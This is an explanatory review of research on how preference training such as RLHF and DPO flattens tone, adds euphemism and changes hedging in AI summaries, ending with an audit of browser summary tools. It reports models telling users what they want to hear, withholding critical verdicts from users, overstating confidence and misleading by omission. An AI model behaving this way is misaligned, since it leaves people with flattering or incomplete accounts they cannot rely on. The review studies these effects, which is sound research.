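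L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the winning summary becomes more likely than it was under the starting model and the losing one becomes less likely. DPO has no separate KL penalty. Instead, β keeps the model close to the starting model, because with a larger β a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to fit the graders' choices.

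### How disagreement can favour flat wording

Neither formula mentions tone. Any push toward neutral wording has to come from the rewards or from the starting model.

Suppose a phrase's reward is the average of its raters' scores. If 60% of raters like a charged phrase and give it +1, and the other 40% object to it and give it −2, its reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. A neutral phrase that every rater scores 0 has a higher reward, even though most raters preferred the charged one.

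If the starting model used each phrase half the time, the formula for π* gives these results:

| β | Share of charged phrases after training |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 1 | 45% |

With a small β, a mild average dislike nearly eliminates the charged phrase.

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) offers this kind of averaging as an explanation for flat summaries but does not test it. The explanation also fits numerical ratings better than the pairwise choices used in ordinary RLHF. In a vote, the same raters would choose the charged phrase by 60 to 40, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the minority objects. A standard reward model would then score the charged phrase higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training would make it more common.

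Votes can still favour neutral wording when raters disagree about which side the charged wording should take. For example, raters might compare three summaries of a strike, one hostile to the strikers, one admiring and one neutral. If 40% of raters like the hostile version best and the admiring one least, another 40% have the opposite order, and only 20% like the neutral version best, the neutral version still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. If the starting model wrote each version a third of the time, training with β = 0.1 would make it write the neutral one 97% of the time.

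This seems a good outcome for a strike, but it would not be in the shooting example. If some graders think "Police officers shot dead an unarmed man" sounds hostile to the police, and nobody minds "A man died after an officer-involved incident", training favors the euphemism unless a reward for recall outweighs their objection.

Krasitskii and colleagues also describe neutral words as "low-risk", on the theory that charged words receive more variable rewards. But the objective includes only the average reward, so a phrase that scores +1 half the time and −1 the other half contributes as much as one that always scores 0. Training would steer the model away from charged words only if they also scored lower on average, or if the developer had added a penalty for uncertainty.

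Preference training does not have to produce flat wording, either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a change of style as the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does to a model, and the style it describes includes a lot of emojis. Constantin mentions the growing criticism of chatbots for flattering their users, which is not neutral. Training gives a model the style that graders reward, and graders may well like warmth in a conversation and calm in a news summary.

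### Summaries before and after training

Krasitskii and colleagues tested the effect on summaries directly. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They kept only texts that a classifier rated as clearly positive or clearly negative. They compared SFT models with models trained further by RLHF or DPO, at several values of β.

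Their main measure is sentiment variance, or how widely the summaries' sentiment scores are spread. The variance is 0.25 if half the summaries score 0.5 and half score −0.5, but 0.04 if the scores are 0.2 and −0.2. The table also gives ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap score that accounts for word order.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Drop in variance from SFT | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
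| SFT only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% | 36.2 |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% | 36.8 |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% | 36.7 |

The paper gives the drop as 30–40% for RLHF and 25–30% for DPO, which conceals how much it depends on β.

Variance is an odd measure of neutrality, since summaries that were all equally angry would have a variance of zero. The mix of positive and negative sources makes that unlikely here, and two other results are consistent with the main one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sentiment of the sources and that of the summaries, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, rose from 0.082 after SFT to 0.145 after RLHF. Three people also rated 50 pairs of summaries on a scale where lower means more neutral. The SFT summaries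 averaged 3.4 and the RLHF summaries 2.1, and the raters agreed reasonably well.

These results are fair evidence that preference training flattened the tone of these models' summaries, but they don't show that the summaries lost facts, because the team measured only sentiment and word overlap. ROUGE-L went up slightly, and in the paper's examples the RLHF summaries keep the factual content and change only the emotional expressions. In one example, an SFT summary calls a situation "deeply concerning", where an RLHF model might write a neutral statement of fact. If the source was a news report and the concern was the summarizer's, removing the phrase is good neutralizing.

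The Reddit posts are a harder case because people often write about their own lives, and how devastated someone is by a divorce is part of the story. The study doesn't distinguish these feelings from a summarizer's own commentary, and its main table combines Reddit and news.

The paper also reports that, of eight languages, suppression was strongest in Finnish and Hungarian, which express a lot of meaning through word endings. Its figures don't establish this, because the variance after RLHF was higher for Finnish (0.163) and Hungarian (0.175) than for English (0.121), and the table has no figures from before training. The paper also concludes that summaries copied from the source's sentences keep more feeling than newly written ones, but it reports a lower variance for the copied ones (0.142 against 0.208). Both conclusions would make sense if the figures measured how much sentiment the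 summaries had lost. But then the SFT model, at 0.210, would have lost the most, which contradicts the main finding.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Krasitskii and colleagues calculated how each part of the training objective affected emotional words, and attributed about 82% of the suppression to the KL penalty. In their account, the penalty suppresses rare words, and emotional words are often rare.

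The KL penalty works against the loss of emotional words, because it discourages departures from the SFT model, and using fewer emotional words is a departure. Suppose the SFT model has a 4% chance of writing "horrific" at a given point in a summary, and RLHF has cut this to 1%. The penalty subtracts β times the logarithm of 0.01/0.04, which is negative, so the objective rises. With β = 0.1, the model gets a bonus of about 0.14 for writing "horrific", which pushes the word's probability back toward 4%.

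A larger β should therefore keep the model closer to its starting point, and sentiment variance should approach 0.210. In the table, sentiment variance instead falls from 0.184 to 0.121 to 0.073 as β increases, and ROUGE-L moves steadily away from its starting value of 35.8. Both columns look as if a larger β had allowed the model to change more.

Several explanations are possible, and each is a problem for the paper. Variance doesn't have to change steadily with β. In principle, light training could flatten the summaries and heavier training could make them emotional again. The reward model would then eventually have to give emotional summaries higher scores, which is not the paper's explanation, and ROUGE-L would have to move back toward its starting value at the same time. Swapped labels or a sign error in the code would explain the RLHF rows, but the DPO rows, which come from a different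 formula, show the same pattern. In DPO, the size of the first training steps is proportional to β, so a larger β might move the model further in a short run, although the usual optimizers cancel much of that effect. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the table gives only one figure for each setting and no margins of error.

Directly measuring how far each model had moved from its SFT version would settle much of this. Training software normally records that number, but the paper doesn't report it.

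The 82% is also not what it seems. For each part of the objective, the paper divides the influence on emotional words into a positive and a negative share:

| Part of the objective | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 42% | 58% |
| KL penalty | 18% | 82% |
| Clipping (a limit on the size of each update) | 25% | 75% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so 82% of the KL penalty's own influence was negative. This doesn't mean the penalty caused 82% of all the suppression. Its share would be 38% if the three parts were equally strong, but the paper doesn't report how strong each part was.

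The published formula behind these shares defines the KL part as log(π/π_ref) and takes its derivative with respect to a word's log-probability. That derivative is 1 for every word, so the team's software must have calculated something other than this formula to get different scores for different words.

### The proposed fix

Krasitskii and colleagues blamed the KL penalty, so they reduced it for words that a dictionary or classifier marks as carrying sentiment. For these words, their method replaces the penalty's coefficient β with β(1 − γ), so γ = 0.3 makes the penalty 30% smaller.

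| Model | Sentiment variance | Sentiment gap from source | ROUGE-L | Reported repair | Share of lost variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.210 | 0.082 | 35.8 | – | – |
| RLHF | 0.121 | 0.145 | 36.8 | – | – |
| RLHF with γ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 36.5 | 18.2% | 42% |
| RLHF with γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 36.3 | 21.7% | 52% |

The reported repair of 18% doesn't match the other columns. RLHF lowered the variance by 0.089, and the fix with γ = 0.3 restored 0.037 of that, or 42%. The team probably divided 0.037 by the full starting variance of 0.210, which gives 17.6%, and so understated how well its method worked. The human ratings also suggest a repair larger than 18%, since the fixed summaries averaged 2.9, more than halfway from 2.1 back to 3.4.

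But the fix may be unnecessary. The RLHF model in this comparison has the same scores as the β = 0.10 model in the earlier table, so setting γ to 0.5 gives emotional words a β of 0.05. Plain RLHF with β = 0.05 for every word had a higher variance (0.184) than either version of the fix and almost the same ROUGE-L (36.2). On these numbers, a developer would do at least as well by lowering β for every word, without needing a list of emotional words.

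Weakening the penalty has the same theoretical problem as the diagnosis. If the reward model gives emotional words lower scores, a weaker penalty should let training remove more of them. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may contribute to the flat tone, because their method restored only part of the lost variance.

Even a fix that worked perfectly would target emotional words rather than facts. It would make it easier for a model to keep "heartbreaking", regardless of who felt that way, but it wouldn't help the model keep "patrol officer" or "ran away", which sentiment dictionaries are unlikely to include.

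### Other causes of a flat tone

Preference training is only one of several things that could make an AI summary calm, and some of the others act before it begins.

Shortening a text may be enough to make it more neutral, even without preference training. A summarizer that has to cut an article by 90% will usually drop the adjectives before the events. Krasitskii and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which summaries lost sentiment across languages and types of system and preference training was not the explanation. Their new results fit this, since the sentiment gap between source and summary was already 0.082 before RLHF, more than half the gap afterwards. Part of that early gap may come from choosing sources that a classifier had rated as strongly emotional. Some of those ratings will have been too high by chance, and summaries of the same texts would tend to get more moderate ones.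 Shortening also doesn't always make a text calm, since tabloid headlines are short and often emotional.

Models may also learn flat wording from the texts they imitate, such as news reports in pretraining and editors' summaries in fine-tuning. The formula for π* shows how this wording can persist through preference training. Suppose the starting model writes "died" 98% of the time and "shot dead" 2% of the time. If graders are indifferent between the two, training doesn't change these shares. If they prefer "shot dead" by 60 to 40, its share rises to 54% with β = 0.1, but only to 3% with β = 1. A strong KL penalty can therefore keep summaries euphemistic, but only if the starting model was already euphemistic. In Krasitskii and colleagues' experiment, the starting model was more emotional than the preference-trained one.

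Safety training may also make summaries more neutral. Developers train models to be careful when a user asks for something violent or hateful, and that caution might carry over to factual summaries of violent events. This is plausible, but it probably doesn't explain the DPO results, because the preference pairs in that experiment came from Reddit posts and news summaries.

The instructions that a company adds to its product can also make summaries neutral. Claude's system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation in Anthropic's own app, includes the goals on neutral terminology and unsolicited opinions. Anthropic reports that this can substantially change the answers. A flat summary from a finished product, such as one of the browser assistants that Xia and colleagues audited, could therefore come from a few sentences of instructions that the company could quickly change.

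Comparing tuned and untuned versions of the same model rules out some of these explanations. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for the patterns of internal activity that correspond to different emotions. During text generation, these patterns were more distinct in the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B than in the untuned one (0.441 against 0.633, where lower means more distinct). The difference was small for Llama 3.1 8B (0.493 against 0.531) and absent for Mistral 7B. These results are evidence against the idea that tuning generally erases a model's representation of emotion. They are only weak evidence about summaries, though, because a model can represent anger and still write "expressed concerns".

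An experiment to separate the causes would have one model summarize the same articles after each stage of its training, with no system prompt and a fixed summary length. People would also write summaries of that length, to show how much feeling is lost through shortening alone. The experiment would repeat the last training stage with different rewards and a wide range of β. Most importantly, it would measure recall at each stage, along with the change in tone.

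## Whether training makes models hedge and say less

The common claim that RLHF makes models hedge conflates three behaviours that affect readers differently, all of which could appear in a summary of the shooting.

| Behaviour | Example | When it loses information |
|---|---|---|
| Marking real uncertainty | "The man may have been armed", where witnesses disagree | Never, if the doubt is real |
| Declining to take a position | "Opinions differ on whether the shooting was justified" | When the source or the evidence takes a position, for example because an inquiry ruled the shooting unjustified |
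| Being vague about known facts | "A man died after an incident", where the source reports that officers shot him | Whenever the missing fact matters |

Because dropping an honest hedge also misleads readers, training that reduced hedging across the board could make summaries worse.

### Factual questions

On questions with a right answer, preference training has mostly made models sound surer. The best-known evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023 on 284 multiple-choice exam questions. When asked plainly, the models expressed confidence or doubt in only 5% of their answers. The team then tried 48 other prompts, most of which asked the models to show how sure they were. With these prompts, 20% of answers included phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and 14% included phrases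 of doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

Training seems to make models express certainty more often than doubt. In both the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions trained with RLHF did this, while the base models, which have had no preference training, expressed doubt more often.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Standard reward models convert a gap in scores into a predicted chance of winning, and the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged answers predicts that graders would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The human choices used to train the model showed a much weaker preference, with hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. The comparison is rough, because those texts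 differed in many ways besides hedging, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight human dislike of hedging into a heavy penalty.

The dislike is reasonable when the answer is correct, since "I think it's Paris" is worse than "Paris", but it does harm when the model is guessing. In another part of the study, 25 people saw only how an answer began and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. So a model can sound confident to readers just by dropping its hedges.

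Later work mostly supports this. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence, and that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on five sets of questions. A review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), describes similar biases in a reward model and in a model trained with DPO. But it also cites a finding that RLHF made models' stated confidence percentages match their accuracy better, even though it made the underlying probabilities match worse. The percentages could have improved and still been too high, or the results may differ because the studies tested different models.

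In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that five open models assigned to their answers before and after post-training, which includes both fine-tuning on examples and preference training. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions and called an answer near-certain if the model gave the answer's words an average probability of at least 95%. Near-certain wrong answers were 10 to 35 times more common after post-training.

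Those multiples are so large partly because the base models were rarely near-certain about anything. A more useful figure, calculated from the study's counts, is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong. It rose from 3–4% in the base models to between 11% and 26% in the trained ones, so near-certainty became a much less reliable sign that an answer was correct. The trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models when they received bare prompts instead of chat messages.

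Preference training and the fine-tuning before it probably both contribute. Huang and colleagues followed one family of Llama models through each stage and found that fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, while preference training widened the lead of the chosen answer over the others. In their tests, a version of DPO that limits this lead cut errors made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

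All of this concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, not how the answers are worded. A model can assign a probability of 99% to the words "I'm not sure." But if its probabilities no longer separate answers that are likely to be right from guesses, they provide less basis for an accurate hedge.

Models also rarely decline to answer, even when they have good reason to. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models maths, medical and science questions, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and as the penalty rose they soon scored worse than if they had abstained every time. The paper attributes this to training on problems with checkable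 answers, where abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer and a guess may earn more.

### Bolder claims with more weasel words

One experiment found that models sounded both surer and vaguer after the same training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied small Llama models that advised shoppers in a simulated marketplace, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. In each test, the shopper wanted a particular feature, and the team controlled what the model knew about whether the cheapest product had it.

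| What Llama-3-8B knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model had no information either way, its answers expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. Yet the trained model also used more weasel words, which Liang and colleagues define as vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest our product may help". Weasel words increased by 26.8% in the marketplace test and by roughly 10% in each of two other tests, one on AI assistants in various jobs and one on political questions.

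This is the most direct support for the claim that RLHF makes models hedge, because it compares the same models before and after RLHF. It has two weaknesses. First, a reward for instant customer satisfaction is cruder than what a careful developer would use. Second, a language model counted the weasel words. Human raters barely agreed with one another on this task, though the model's answers matched the human majority fairly well.

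After RLHF, the behavior that most harmed shoppers was making true statements that mislead by omission, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The harm from this behavior nearly doubled with training. Weasel words were associated with slightly worse purchases before RLHF and had no significant effect afterwards. An answer that misleads by omission has perfect precision but poor recall, much like a euphemistic summary, and it need not contain any hedges.

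Liang and colleagues also counted weasel words in answers to political questions from five finished models from 2024. They appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions about political opinions and 83% of GPT-4o mini's. Many of these may be fine, since "it could be argued" accurately describes a contested opinion. The results on conspiracy theories look worse, because the evidence there favors one side. When users asked about such theories in bad faith, 91% of GPT-4o mini's answers contained weasel words. But the definition includes phrases like "many experts say", so an answer that cited experts to firmly reject a theory could count too.

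### Vagueness about known facts

Being vague when the facts are available is the behaviour closest to euphemism, and reward models seem to encourage it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four public reward models on 100 questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to be broad and general, and then rewrote that version to be specific again. Because both the vague and the specific versions were rewrites, they differed mainly in vagueness and were about the same length.

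The paper illustrates the difference with two answers to a question about exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. Nothing in the vague answer is false, and it seems more comprehensive.

The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Their rankings differed from those of the majority of human judges on more than half of the questions, which is worse than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so graders may penalize them less. Because the questions needed expert knowledge, the human judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about. Ordinary graders might be more easily impressed by vague answers.

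The team also reduced the problem fairly easily by training the reward models further on about 1,000 pairs in which a deliberately vague answer was marked as worse. The models' preference for vague answers fell by 30 percentage points, and their results on a general test of reward models barely changed.

This makes it plausible that preference training rewards vagueness, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with these reward models to see whether its answers became vaguer. The vagueness they studied also differs from softening. It replaces one detailed point with many shallow ones, whereas a softened phrase like "a man died after an incident" is short and makes only one point. A reward model that gives high scores for broad coverage might even score a summary higher for mentioning who fired.

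### Contested questions and unwelcome verdicts

Current models often hold back a judgement when it would be about the user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Each model first evaluated the post as a story about somebody else, then received it as a message from the user.

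In one post, a juror admits recognizing the defendant as a bully from college, keeping quiet about it and pushing the jury toward a conviction. Asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the juror was the user, the model replied that it must have been a surprising experience and that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld from the user 27.7% of the critical verdicts it gave about a stranger, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. Shifts toward harsher verdicts were rare, so random variation can't explain the pattern. Users lost information in these cases, because the model had reached a verdict and didn't share it. But part of the gap may come from the prompts. The prompt about a stranger asked for an evaluation, while the user's prompt contained only the post, and it may be reasonable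 not to give a verdict when nobody asks for one.

The models withheld verdicts more often when a system prompt described the user as upset. If the user had been feeling lonely, the share of withheld verdicts rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points. In a second test, with 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, models that disagreed with a post rarely switched to agreeing with it and more often stopped taking any position. GPT-4o did the latter 58 points more often when the user was distressed, although that figure is based on only about 38 posts that it had originally disagreed with. Claude changed very little in this test.

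Models also hedge more when they argue against something than when they argue for it. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 16 languages for texts supporting or opposing positions on 14 topics, such as environmental policies and immigration. The opposing texts scored 0.43 points higher for hedging on a five-point scale, and they were more hedged in every language. Models refused to write opposing texts 2.86 times as often as supporting ones, though refusals were only about 1% of all responses and came mostly from three models.

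A user who asks for the case against a policy and gets a hedged version gets less than they asked for, but they lose information only if the evidence supports a firmer case. The positions included "democratic governance" and "medical services", and a writer who has to argue against medical services may have good reason to sound tentative.

Developers don't ask for any of this. OpenAI's rule against concealing relevant facts and Anthropic's goal of comprehensiveness both discourage it. Both allow tact, but the juror needed to hear that staying silent was wrong.

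### Essays written with a model

People who let a model write for them may also end up with text that takes no position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to work without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all for the writing, and 27 had it generate much of the text. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

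The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase. For example, if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. One sentence in the paper's introduction seems to suggest that 70% of the writers changed their position, which the figure does not show.

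The comparison is also weaker than the random assignment makes it look, because participants who were given access to a model chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness is more likely to let the model write the essay and to be content with a neutral one. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the headline figure leaves out the 28 light users. Heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

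In a separate part of the paper, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. When asked for a general revision, the models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions generally changed either kind by less than 5%. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, which made the essays less personal.

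The edits made the essays' vocabulary more emotional and moved many of them toward supporting self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, deleted the hedge "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason and made the sentence contradict itself.

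These results are hard to reconcile with a general drift toward caution. They also show why tone and position need separate measurements. An essay on whether money brings happiness can use glowing language without taking a position, or take a firm position in a calm tone.

### What summarizing does to hedges

A summarizer can remove hedges just by turning speech into prose. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used Qwen2, a small open model from 2024, to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of", "I wonder" and "I feel that", fell from about 5% of the words to 0.9%. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", rose slightly. Emotional words fell from 4.4% to 3.5%.

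Words expressing certainty also became less common, so the summaries did not become more assertive overall. They read more like a textbook, with a larger share of terms associated with institutions and technical expertise. Many of the lost hedges probably mattered little, since people say "kind of" out of habit as well as from doubt. But a speaker who keeps saying "I feel that" is signalling that a claim about cancer rests on a hunch, and a formal summary can hide this.

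Wake and colleagues then asked another language model to judge whether each video was medically sound. The model mistook 1 of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries. This comparison overstates the advantage of the full transcripts, because the model called almost everything misleading when it read them, including 6 of the 10 sound videos. Even so, the summaries clearly made misleading videos look more credible.

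The missing hedges and emotion may not explain the model's mistakes. The team also tried copying out only the sentences about medicine, word for word and with nearby context. This left the rate of hedges almost unchanged, yet the model still mistook 9 misleading videos for sound ones. In a check of eight videos, this method had missed 77% of the relevant sentences. Lost content can therefore cause some of the errors by itself, and the study doesn't show how many more the change in style caused.

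### Is the claim true?

On factual questions, preference training has more often made models express too little doubt, so the claim that "RLHF makes models hedge" is false there. It is partly true for advice and political questions, where Liang and colleagues measured more weasel words after RLHF, though only in small models. The advice also contained far more unfounded claims after RLHF. Current models clearly withhold verdicts from users, and training is a likely cause, but Li and colleagues didn't demonstrate this because they tested only finished models. The claim is untested for summaries. Wake and colleagues found fewer hedges after summarizing, but they did not compare models with and without preference training.

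A developer who accepted the slogan might penalize every hedge in a model's summaries. The penalty would discourage "the man may have been armed", where the doubt is real, but would not affect "a man died after an officer-involved incident", which contains no hedge.

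## What AI tools do to the tone of news and posts

Most of the training experiments used small models in a laboratory. Xia and colleagues tested the summaries that ordinary readers get from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet.

The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning). In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser, used the default command to request a summary and saved the answer. After discarding failed attempts, very short articles and pages with only video or audio, the team had 13,777 articles that all three browsers had summarized. The team had also planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two outlets known for combative writing, but the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages.

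### How much calmer the summaries were

The negativity classifier gave only a yes or no, while GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. In the table, a summary counts as calmer if the rating dropped at all, including from strong anger to moderate.

| | Agreement with a human labeller | Articles with the feeling that got a calmer summary | Articles without it whose summary had it |
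|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 85% | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 80% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 74% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

These are averages across browsers that differed a good deal. Edge toned down 73% of the angry articles, Chrome 53% and Comet 42%.

The percentages also exaggerate the change, because the labels contain errors. If half of all articles were negative, no summary changed the tone, and the classifier mislabelled 15% of texts at random, about a quarter of the articles labelled negative would still seem to get a calmer summary, because either the article or the summary was mislabelled. The same share of articles labelled calm would seem to get a negative summary. In the audit only 8.8% did, so the rate of random errors must have been below 15%. If these errors were equally common in both directions, they account for at most about 9 of the 34.8 points.

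The totals avoid most of this problem because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. This table, calculated from the audit's counts, gives the share of all texts with each label.

| | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 49.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Any anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Strong anger | 5.7% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Any fear | 77.6% | 65.3% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
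| Strong fear | 13.7% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 9.4% |

The summaries were calmer. Negative texts became about a quarter less common, and strong anger almost disappeared. But most of the fear remained, and over a third of the summaries were still negative.

Shortening alone would also remove some of the feeling. If one sentence in 20 expresses anger, a 40-sentence article has an 87% chance of containing at least one angry sentence, but eight random sentences from it have only a 34% chance. Xia and colleagues' figures fit this explanation for anger and fear, since longer articles were more likely to lose both. Article length made no clear difference to the drop in negativity, so something else probably caused it. All three browsers summarized the same articles, so the gap between them also needs another explanation, unless Edge's summaries were much shorter than Comet's.

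The audit has no human-written summaries for comparison, and human summaries aren't always milder than their sources. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from UN climate reports, their official summaries and newspaper coverage. The official summaries tended toward the more severe end of the technical evidence, and the newspapers went further in that direction. Both stayed within the accepted scientific ranges, and the shift came mostly from emphasizing the larger figures. The comparison measured how severe the claims were rather than how emotional the wording was, but it shows that shortening a text can make bad news sound worse.

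An earlier test of AI summaries of broadcast interviews found changes in tone that were more evenly balanced between the two directions. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that 9–13% of interviews went from negative to neutral when small or older models summarized them, while 7–9% went from neutral to negative. In the browser audit, the comparable shares of all articles were about 17% and 4%. The most common change in Amazon reviews in the same 2025 test was from positive to neutral. Because the models toned down praise as well as bad news, a general tendency toward moderate wording explains these results better than an effort to spare readers.

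### Crime, personal stories and criticism

The browsers removed the most negativity from crime news, where euphemism is a particular concern. The audit's 772 crime articles include reports of police shootings. After adjustment for browser, outlet leaning and article length, the odds that a negative article got a neutral summary were about four times as high for crime as for a baseline of miscellaneous topics such as housing and sport. The odds were also significantly higher for guns, the war in Ukraine and the conflicts in the Middle East, at about 1.5 to 2.2 times the baseline.

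Fear in crime news barely changed. The browsers reduced it in 17% of the crime articles that had it and introduced it in 18% of those that didn't. Anger fell even more often in crime news than in the baseline. This pattern would make sense if the summaries dropped the outrage about a crime but kept the crime itself. If they had made stabbings and shootings sound harmless, fear would probably have fallen too, though a model that rates fear could detect it in any mention of a stabbing, however vague. Finding out would require comparing the summaries with the articles.

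Xia and colleagues also found that 72.7% of the articles with a personal tone got a more impersonal summary, which they count as an improvement in quality. But their definition of personal tone covers both the writer's own opinions and human interest, such as the story of one family in a report on evictions. By this measure, a summary of the police shooting that dropped the sister's screams would count as better journalism. The published figures don't separate opinion from human interest.

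Substantive criticism seems to survive summarizing fairly well. Xia and colleagues read 20 partisan articles and their 60 summaries to see why the browsers treated praise and blame differently. Writers often praised a politician through friendly framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary could easily remove. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so it stayed in. The figures from the larger sample support this only for Republicans. The browsers neutralized 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6% of hostile ones, but the figures for Democrats were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The team's explanation is that attacks on Democrats are often a side theme in articles that praise Republicans, so a summary can more easily play them down.

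Edge tended to soften positions the most. For one article, Comet's summary said the writer "argues" that blaming Trump was misleading. Edge's summary first said the article "discusses whether" he was responsible, then gave the writer's case against a critic. "Discusses whether" could describe an article on either side of the question, so it omits the writer's position. Edge also introduced its summaries as "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats, so the system may have been reacting to the politics of the page.

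The audit's accuracy score measures precision, so it doesn't count what these summaries left out. GPT-5.5 checked each summary sentence against the article and found that 82.8% were fully supported, 2.5% contradicted the article and 14.7% contained something the article didn't confirm. People who checked 880 of the sentences agreed with it 94% of the time. The result is good evidence that browsers rarely invent news, since a closer reading found wholly made-up claims in only about 1% of sentences.

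### Summaries that came out harsher

Some summaries added negative feeling to a calm article. Xia and colleagues read the clearest cases, 159 articles that became more negative in all three browsers and 70 that became more fearful. Each group was about 2% of the articles that had started without that feeling. They found almost no invented facts. The summaries had mostly cut hedges and background, which made the criticism more prominent.

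In one case, a 20-paragraph MSNBC article used quotations from both sides and detailed calculations to examine a promise to send taxpayers a share of the savings from government cuts. The summaries opened with blunt verdicts, such as that the payments were "almost certainly not going to happen". Someone who read the full article may well have reached the same conclusion, but would also have seen the other side's case and the calculations, and could have disagreed.

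A small change of wording can also make a claim stronger. One article said Trump had made few attempts to win over Nikki Haley, a defeated rival, or her supporters, but the summary said he had made none. In this case, the accuracy check correctly marked the sentence as a contradiction.

In another case, GPT-5.2 rated summaries as more fearful than the article, but the rating is more doubtful than the summaries. The article reported that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries told the same events in chronological order, beginning with the outbreak, so the reader loses no information.

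### When people ask a model to rephrase a post

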